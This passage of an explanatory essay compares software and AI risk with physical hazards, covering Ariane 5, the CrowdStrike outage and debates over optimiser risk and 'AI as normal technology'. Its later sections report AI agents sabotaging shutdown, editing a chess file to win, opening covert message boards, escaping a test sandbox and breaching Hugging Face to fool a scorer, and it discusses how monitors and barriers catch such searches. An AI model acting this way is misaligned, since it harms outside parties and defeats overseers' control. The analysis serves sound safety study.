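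She blames much of the trouble on what she calls the curse of flexibility. Someone who adds a hundredth linkage to a mechanical device has to find room for it and pay for the metal, whereas a programmer can add a hundredth condition in a minute. Physical limits used to keep designs simple enough to understand, but programmers have to limit complexity themselves.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it swerved off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the findings on the failure, reports that the two instruments measuring the rocket's orientation and movement, one of them a backup for the other, had failed simultaneously.

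According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software, and the software was nearly the same as on the older Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running for a while after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, a feature they used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but engineers left it in, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

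Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. One value in the alignment routine rose with that speed and became too large for the program to convert from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error but protected only four of them, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three could never get large enough to cause one.

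The specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind. The backup shut down first, and the active unit shut down for the same reason within a tenth of a second. The active unit then sent a diagnostic message, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the force of the air broke the rocket apart.

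Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the fault is a random hardware failure, such as a loose connection, because the other unit is probably fine. The designers had planned only for such failures. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that this resulted in the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

This is a common-mode failure, where one cause makes several components fail at once. Suppose each of two units has a one in a thousand chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, both units fail on one flight in a million. Let *p* be the chance that a unit fails and *β* the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both units. The chance of losing both is about *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)². If *β* is 10%, this is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the independent figure. If every failure is a design error in shared software, *β* is 100%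 and the backup gives no protection.

Writing about missile defence, Parnas said he had seen software cope with broken components only when, among other conditions, the breakdowns were unlikely and statistically independent. Writing a second, different program is not a sure remedy. Leveson describes an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software. In flight tests, the control software worked perfectly, and all the software problems came from the much more complex code that managed the two versions.

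Ariane 5 fits Leveson's argument better than Parnas's, because the fault was not hard to find by testing. In 1992 the project decided to use software models of the units instead of the real ones in its full flight simulations. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's own flight path would have exposed the fault.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, a common-mode failure affected computers worldwide. CrowdStrike's security program Falcon watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an error there can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent a routine update describing new attack techniques, and Windows computers that received it began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

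CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature added in February, whose definition listed 21 inputs although the code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm until July, because every earlier update had a wildcard (which matches anything) in the 21st position, and the program never had to read that input. One of the July updates required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

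CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but all 12 of its automated test cases also had the wildcard. A separate program that checked updates before release approved this one because it relied on the definition, which specified 21 inputs, rather than the code, which supplied 20. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that four earlier updates of the same type had worked normally. This is close to what Parnas described, since months of success with one kind of input did not show whether the software could handle the next.

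The 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* measured downtime at internet addresses belonging to 759 American hospitals. Parametrix, an insurance company, produced *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) five days after the outage. Its figure is a model's estimate of direct losses at the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

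On Ariane 5, the shared fault made a backup fail too, but only within one machine. The CrowdStrike update caused simultaneous failures at organisations that had little to do with each other, such as hospitals and airlines, which would normally have problems at different times. Macs, Linux machines and computers that were offline were not affected.

CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it did neither for updates like the one in July. If it had started with one machine in a hundred and stopped when those crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. It has since introduced staged releases for these updates too.

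### Physical machines with the same problems

The sociologist Charles Perrow found accidents caused by interactions between parts in chemical and nuclear plants well before software was widely used to control machines, and Leveson takes the term "system accident" from him. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable, though not necessarily frequent. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. Nuclear plants have both properties, while dams, in his view, are tightly coupled but fairly simple.

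His leading example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. An indicator in the control room misled the operators because it showed the electrical signal to a valve, not the valve's actual position. In STAMP's terms, the operators had a wrong model of the plant, and this error did not require software.

Leveson can accept all this. She applies STAMP to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened because a rubber seal failed to hold back hot gas, and to the 1984 gas leak at a factory in Bhopal, India, which followed years of cost-cutting. She claims only that software makes accidents caused by interactions between components more common, because it makes complicated designs easy to build. This is plausible, but it means that the underlying danger is complexity, so a simple program may be safer than a complicated refinery.

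Parnas's contrast is also less sharp than the beam example suggests, because physical systems can collapse suddenly. A steel ruler 30 centimetres long, 2.5 centimetres wide and a millimetre thick, stood on end with both ends free to pivot, stays straight under a load until the load reaches π²*EI*/*L*², about 4.7 kilograms. Then it bows sideways and gives way. Parnas allows for this by ruling out surprises only while components stay within their normal operating range.

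Engineers can usually find a physical threshold more easily than one in a program. The same formula gives the buckling load of every slender column, and someone who doesn't trust the calculation can make the column twice as thick. Engineers can't add a safety margin to a program in the same way. But this advantage depends on understanding the physics. Leveson points out that high-pressure steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century because engineers didn't know what was happening inside them. By that comparison, thresholds in programs may be harder to find because software engineering is a young field.

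NASA's space shuttle software, which had very few errors in flight, offers some support for this. Leveson credits careful planning, extensive testing and strict management, which few companies want to adopt, and concludes that the unreliability of most software is not technically necessary.

The most practical reply is that people can repair software quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, and no car maker could recall a faulty brake that fast. Parnas himself thought software became reliable only through repairs in the field. He describes programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks in Vietnam that carried computers and had debugging notes on their walls. He doubted missile defence partly because a nuclear war would be over before anyone could fix the program.

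Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that someone had to apply the workaround on each machine unless the organisation could automate it. About 99% of the affected program's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage. Being able to repair millions of computers in an hour also carries a risk, because a faulty update can spread through the same channel, as CrowdStrike's did.

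### Programs that nobody wrote

Parnas and Leveson developed these arguments for programs that people write line by line. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from its model weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network does well on examples.

Neural networks don't fit neatly into Parnas's classification. Their internal calculations are mostly continuous, like the sagging of the beam, but even in a continuous function, a small change in input can greatly change the output. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a network misidentify it. Language models also take words as input, and deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

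Small amounts of training can also have surprisingly broad effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extra training on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the time on one selected set of questions. The extra training was a much larger change than a one-symbol error, but testing only the model's coding would not have revealed its effect on other answers.

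Leveson's point about parts that work as specified is hard to apply to a neural network, because no specification says what any particular weight should do. In 2019 she argued that AI should be kept out of the control of nuclear weapons altogether because nobody could provide adequate assurance about it. Her idea of constraints is easier to apply. Engineers who don't understand a network can still put a simple interlock between it and a chemical reactor, so that the catalyst valve stays shut until water is flowing. This works when someone can state the constraint in terms of equipment such as valves, but it helps much less with a system that gives medical advice.

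Common-mode failure applies to AI models almost unchanged, since every copy of a model has the same weights. Models from different companies are not fully independent either. Elliot Kim and three colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random mistakes would agree only a third of the time. Using one model to check another therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

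Developers can roll back a neural network much as they can other software. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, a problem that OpenAI's tests before release had missed. Repairing a network is harder. CrowdStrike's engineers could find and correct the miscount, but a network has no line of code that makes it flatter people, and retraining it to stop may change how it behaves elsewhere.

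## The view that pursuing goals differs from releasing energy

An AI model that flatters people keeps doing so until its developers withdraw it, and it does nothing to stop them. Some AI researchers worry more about optimisers, systems that search possible actions for those that score best on some goal. They argue that an optimiser can respond to safety measures, most of which assume that the hazard won't.

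The psychologist William James described the difference in 1890. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and stay there. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he keeps the same goal and changes his path, climbing the wall or going round it.

Fire and fission behave like the filings. A fire spreads to whatever nearby fuel is hot enough to burn, so a wide enough strip of bare ground can stop it. It can't wait to spread until the fire crew is asleep. Control rods absorb neutrons in a reactor, and the chain reaction doesn't learn to avoid them.

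Water is a harder case because it gets through every crack it touches. But it can't go uphill first to come down on the other side. A system that compares whole plans can accept a step that makes things worse for a while, as a chess program does when it gives up its queen to force checkmate. The strongest form of the argument depends on this ability to plan beyond the next step, which requires neither consciousness nor ill will.

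The usual method of training AI systems repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in whichever direction reduces the error, much as water flows downhill. Such a process can't plan, but it can produce something capable of planning, as evolution did with people.

### From Wiener to Yudkowsky and Soares

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that Victorian machines were far less hazardous because they "involved only power". Newer machines could also learn, and a draughts program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

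Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but thought they might do so too late. He compared them to a patient whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. An off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to use it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

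The factory only fails to stop, so it is a weak example of an optimiser. Wiener's other example is a better one. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games, and it might find a policy that wins the games on points but would destroy the country. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

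In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky stressed that such a machine need not be hostile. He wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He also retold a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network seemed to work, but its users discovered that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and that it had learned to recognise the weather instead. Nobody has traced the story to a documented project, and it may be a legend.

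In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known example of why a machine might resist being switched off: a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to keep its off switch out of reach, even if its own survival isn't part of that goal.

Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. He and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, analysed this as a game in 2017. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for its owner, who will stop the plan only if it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best by letting the owner switch it off.

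The robot gains nothing by waiting if it is certain that its plan is good, and waiting makes the expected outcome worse if it expects the owner to make mistakes. The result also applies to an idealised robot, and nobody has shown how to give a large neural network lasting uncertainty of this kind.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most drastic version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They predict that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that developers grow AI systems by training them, and that a system trained to produce a result may end up pursuing a goal that only overlaps with it. Similarly, people invented contraception even though evolution selected them for passing on their genes.

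Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would combine the difficulties of launching a space probe, running a nuclear reactor and securing a computer. Engineers can't reach a probe to repair it, a reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and attackers search a computer for its weakest point. This is a good account of why controlling a superintelligence might be hard, but it doesn't justify near certainty about the outcome. Nielsen, who takes the risk seriously, thinks the current arguments on both sides aren't very good, and contrasts them with the evidence that made physicists accept that time can slow down.

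### The argument in steps

Philosophers have tried to make the reasoning more explicit. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, treat loss of control as a danger new to AI, whereas they think AI weapons and arms races have much in common with nuclear ones. As a comparison with physical hazards, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Capable systems search over means, including means their designers never considered.
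2. Many different goals make the same means useful. Money, computing hardware, information and continued operation help with almost any task.
3. Designers usually score a system on a proxy goal, something measurable that stands in for what they want.
4. A system that pursues a slightly wrong goal with powerful means can do great harm.
5. Barriers designed for passive hazards assume that the hazard doesn't adapt, so they will work less well against such a system.

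Means that are useful for almost any goal are called instrumental goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described them in 2008 as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open the possibility that engineers could counteract them. Vold and Harris also conclude only that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence, which is much weaker than saying that someone probably will.

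The weakest step in the argument is the one from a slightly wrong goal to great harm. A spelling checker with a slightly wrong goal makes a few silly corrections. The harm can be large only if the system searches widely and controls things that matter, and people can limit both.

Suppose a barrier has 200 places where there could be a hole, each with a 1% chance of having one. A falling rock that hits one of these places at random has a 1% chance of getting through. A system that tries all 200 gets through if any of them has a hole, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With three such barriers in a row, the rock's chance falls to one in a million, while the system's is still 65%.

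A fourth barrier would only reduce the system's chance of getting through from 65% to 56%. An alarm helps much more. If each failed attempt has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the search, the system gets through three barriers only about 4% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real holes are seldom independent, but the example shows why detecting a search is so important to guarding against it.

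### A search scored on the wrong thing

Suppose a program runs a dam above a town. The owners want fewer floods, so they tell the program to choose the plan that would set off the fewest flood alarms at the town's river gauge.

| Plan | Alarms per year | Days of flooding per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the gates as they are | 12 | 12 |
| Release some water before each storm | 4 | 4 |
| Do that and keep the reservoir lower all winter | 2 | 2 |
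| Send water down an old channel that enters the town below the gauge | 0 | 15 |
| Open every gate at once, so that the surge sweeps the gauge away | 1 | 9 |

If the program considers only the first three plans, it makes the right choice, and the owners have good reason to trust the gauge. If it considers all five, it picks the old channel and the town floods more often than before. The wider search produces a worse result, although the program has done what its owners specified. If they forbid it to use the channel, it sweeps the gauge away, which looks like an attempt to defeat them even though it isn't.

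The gauge measures flooding well for ordinary plans, but the search finds the unusual ones for which it doesn't. Real programs do this too, and developers call it reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known case in which a program in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

### Evidence from 2025

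In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, told several language models to beat a strong chess program. To win, some of them edited the file that recorded where the pieces were, though nobody had told them to cheat.

Palisade also tested whether models would let a computer shut them down in the middle of a series of maths problems. In one version, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. This looked like the behaviour of Russell's coffee robot. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The models may have misjudged which instruction mattered more, which is reassuring about their motives, but unclear instructions could still lead them to resist shutdown.

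### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger example came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent, a copy of a model that can take many actions in a row, had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

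METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be done. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test, and they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they got each flag. (To say that an agent believed something is shorthand for the reasoning text it produced, which may not fully explain its actions.)

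METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. METR classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and attacking another company did not improve their score.

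This resembles the dam example, with the agents' mistaken beliefs about the scorer in the role of the gauge. Their actions also fit Omohundro's predictions about instrumental goals. Two thirds of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and OpenAI reports that some stopped their own tasks to collect access and information that might help the group.

The incident also shows how a search can get round a repair. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI's security team closed one known route and rebuilt the service that agents had been using to communicate, which erased an earlier message board. By 8 July, agents that OpenAI had launched after the repair had built another board by a different method. The new method therefore came from a new search rather than from a single system continuing an old plan.

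Detection was poor. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board, but the people handling the July repair didn't realise what this meant. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That judgement is in hindsight, but it is consistent with the arithmetic about alarms.

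ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta made admissions similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

### Whether the agents had lasting aims

Sceptics can point out that a system needs a fairly stable goal to pursue it for long, and that the agents' goals were unstable. One agent decided that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then reversed that decision when another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board, called the activity unethical and left. The agents also overwrote each other's work and complained about it.

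The agents also did not consistently protect themselves. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs or make them fail, because the results might help the others. This fits the broader argument better than the view that every AI will try to preserve itself, since staying in operation is useful to an agent only as long as it helps with the goal.

Their behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. A lasting aim to break into computers should be harder to remove than by changing the instructions and software. A hundredfold reduction may still leave some incidents when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

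The agents tried hard to fool the automatic scorer but rarely showed any intent to deceive people. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse, whether they were part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced their behaviour. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents involved were copies of that model.

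Supporters of the optimiser argument can reply that harm doesn't require lasting aims. A chess program pursues no goal between games and still beats almost everyone. In Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot", and a reader suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task and found communication and concealment useful. OpenAI's evidence partly supports this. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training rewarded them. The model may have acquired a habit, though not a plan, that carries over from one task to the next.

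The reply works for harm on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. It works less well for Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, because a system that set out to defeat humanity would have to keep pursuing that goal through a long series of steps, and the July agents couldn't reliably keep pursuing theirs for a week. That may change, since AI companies are working to make agents stick to long tasks.

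### Bacteria, tax avoiders and burglars

Another objection is that people have always faced hazards that adapt. Hospitals had trouble with penicillin-resistant bacteria within a few years of the drug's widespread use. When England taxed houses by their number of windows, owners bricked some up. Burglars look for unlocked doors. Even Haddon named his list of safety strategies after the escape of tigers, which can look for gaps in a fence.

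This is right, and adaptation didn't begin with computer science. But the older examples all have limits that AI agents may lack. Bacteria don't plan, and each intermediate form in their evolution has to survive and reproduce. People who avoid taxes can plan, but they need time to find a loophole and tell others about it. A burglar gets tired, fears prison and can't make copies of himself. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours of one agent's discovery.

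AI agents therefore differ from human attackers mostly in speed and numbers, and how much this matters depends on the defenders. Defenders can use AI too, and they can switch off the computers that their own agents run on, an option they don't have against human attackers. If the objection is right that an optimiser resembles a burglar more than a fire, engineers should borrow from security as well as from accident prevention, by giving agents only the access they need and monitoring how they use it.

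### Systems that only answer questions

Many AI systems don't act on the world. When someone asks for a translation or a recipe, the system produces text and does nothing more until the next question. Such a system would gain little from money or continued operation, and a person can ignore a bad answer.

A system that mostly answers questions can still have a proxy goal. One example is OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, which had learned to produce replies that users liked rather than replies that were good for them. The harm was limited partly because users had to act on the advice themselves.

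It's also easy to turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. A short program can prompt a model for the next step, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. The model hasn't changed, but nobody has to approve each step. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, is available to the public.

Requiring a person to approve a system's actions therefore protects against much of the danger, as long as that person has time to understand what they are approving. Wiener was already worried in 1960 that people would not have enough time, when the machines he was discussing played draughts. An agent that takes thousands of steps a day leaves its supervisor a few seconds to review each one, and a company that wants the work done quickly has a reason to stop requiring approval.

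## The view that information technology stays within ordinary limits

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will stay under human control. They expect regulation, the slowness of organisations and the cost of mistakes to keep it there, since a company that stops checking its AI agents' work still has to pay for their errors. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. They also mean the word as advice to treat AI as a tool, which people can control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

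### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often group together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use. It may require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law, so it can be very slow even when invention is fast.

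New methods spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues examined about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The health software company Epic tried a more complex method to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but one of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases.

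Learning in the real world also takes time. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a simulated game harms no one. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because their developers had to expand road testing gradually to avoid endangering people.

A tool that makes one task much faster may speed up the whole job only slightly. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI does a fraction *f* of a job *s* times as fast, the whole job gets done 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. With *f* at one third and *s* at 10, the job gets done 1.43 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the job would still get done only 1.5 times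 as fast.

The overall speedup depends heavily on *f*, the share of the job that AI does. If AI did 95% of the job ten times as fast, the whole job would go 6.9 times as fast. People who expect rapid change mostly expect *f* to rise, because they think AI will learn to do the deciding and testing too.

### How factories took up electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical parallel, taken from the economist Paul David, is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced only the engine and gained little. The large gains came when they realised that wires could take power wherever they needed it, so they could arrange machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, training and ways of managing people. The benefits showed up clearly in productivity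 figures only about 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened.

Narayanan thinks companies that treat AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers are repeating the factory owners' mistake. He expects the reorganisation of work around AI to take a couple of decades, and said in July 2026 that it had hardly begun.

The parallel with factory electrification is good on management but weaker on equipment. A factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas an office that wants to use AI already has computers and an internet connection. Some of the 40 years were spent on construction that AI users can skip. We can't tell from the history how many, so it supports a forecast of "slower than the software industry expects" better than a forecast of any particular number of decades.

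### Controlling power

Narayanan and Kapoor think arguments about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence, where such arguments usually start. In their view, more capable AI leads to loss of control only if it first gains power, and they would rather prevent that. Many who fear superintelligence doubt that people can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it the right goals instead.

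People who hold this view take most of their methods from security and safety engineering. An organisation can limit a system's access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour and install automatic cut-offs. They don't think a person should approve every action, because people would often give approval without checking.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot steals paperclips because its owner asked for them "as quickly as possible", no one will let it run a factory. This testing works against a system that misunderstands instructions, but less well against one that behaves well only while people are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the latter an engineering problem that developers can address with testing and monitoring.

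Proponents of this view think the market will help limit the risks, and they point to self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is a small sample, and they admit that the market did not have the same effect on social media. After a car crash it is fairly easy to establish what the car did, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to people.

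### What the view denies

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that very large harms are possible. They write that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models. They worry most about AI making existing problems worse, including inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press. They exclude military AI from their analysis. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

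People who hold this view think that AI and power stations both do harm through the organisations that use them, so inspection, liability and security rules can work for both. They deny that preventing disaster requires treating AI as a separate category of risk with its own emergency measures. They also deny that a sudden advance in a laboratory will cause an equally sudden change outside it, and that greater capability automatically brings power.

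Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is easy to copy. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium. They say that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rival states can match the best systems within months. Joy started from a similar premise but concluded that people should give up some kinds of knowledge, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that attempts at restriction will fail. They would instead strengthen whatever an attacker would target, for example with better email filters against fraud and tighter checks on purchases of dangerous biological materials.

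### Buildings, electricity and off switches

AI also faces material limits. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, the computer scientist Masoud Makrehchi (2025) proposes a test based on these limits, under which AI remains bounded as long as computing hardware, energy and data are scarce. Plentiful hardware and machine-made training data would be a sign that the old patterns no longer apply.

The hardware is conspicuous. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. That is enough for about 470,000 chips if each chip and its share of the cooling use two kilowatts. Running at full power all year, the site would use 8.3 terawatt-hours.

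The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. AI accounts for only part of these totals. The projected growth would strain some local grids, but it also means that the largest AI systems depend on power lines, transformers and cooling equipment that take years to install.

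A company that runs an AI data centre can end a single task, cancel a customer's access, withdraw a model from everyone or cut the power to a building. These steps can quickly stop work on the company's own computers, but they don't affect copies of a model that others hold. Training a leading model takes an enormous site, but many large models can each run on a single server with eight chips. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower, and the building that houses it looks like any other from outside.

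Cutting the power to an AI model doesn't erase its weights, so the company running it can restart it later. The company will often want to, because its customers depend on the service. In July 2025, after an update, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. xAI briefly took it offline, then restored it, and millions of people continued to ask it questions.

The ability to switch off an information-processing system is a real advantage, because a released pathogen cannot be switched off. It is most useful when the system runs in a few known places, someone has noticed it misbehaving, and its owner can do without it.

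### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The Grok episode appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group is known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI improves itself rapidly and overtakes people within a few years. Its members expect AI systems to start improving themselves this way within two to ten years, and think this would make most observations about today's systems irrelevant.

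The group first objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying a sepsis tool, when the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. To show that doctors didn't wait for their hospitals to approve a tool, it cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces are the only adopters that matter much. AI companies face little regulation and are the most skilled users of their own products.

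They point out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so learning from the real world doesn't have to take the two decades that self-driving cars needed. They attribute the difference to how much data the cars' systems needed, and expect future systems to need less. They also see no reason to think human performance is close to the best possible at anything.

They accept that access limits and monitoring are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people. For a much more capable adversary, they prefer the example of espionage. The CIA has excellent computer security but still has to worry that some of its employees might be Russian spies.

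Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other, but they responded to the two main objections in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). On adoption, they distinguish access to a tool from serious use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. That 12% is so far below the 76% in the other survey that the two surveys must have asked different questions or reached very different doctors.

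People who hold this view argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan gives the example of new medicines, which need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients.

The example shows why benefits may arrive slowly, but someone using AI to cause harm doesn't need to run a clinical trial. The journalist Derek Thompson drew a similar distinction in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepted their account of jobs but rejected their account of risk. They replied that their 2025 essay had made separate arguments about the two. An attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about deliberate misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares.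 Those questions are much less settled than whether offices change slowly.

Other critics dispute the comparison with electricity itself. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rightly argues that a gradual arrival doesn't show that something resembles earlier technologies. Nuclear weapons have spread to only nine countries in eight decades, and nobody calls them normal for that reason. Ethan Zuckerman argues in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) that AI is far harder to understand than electricity. Engineers could calculate the current in a factory's wires, but nobody can calculate a neural network's behaviour in a comparable way.

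### Evidence from 2026

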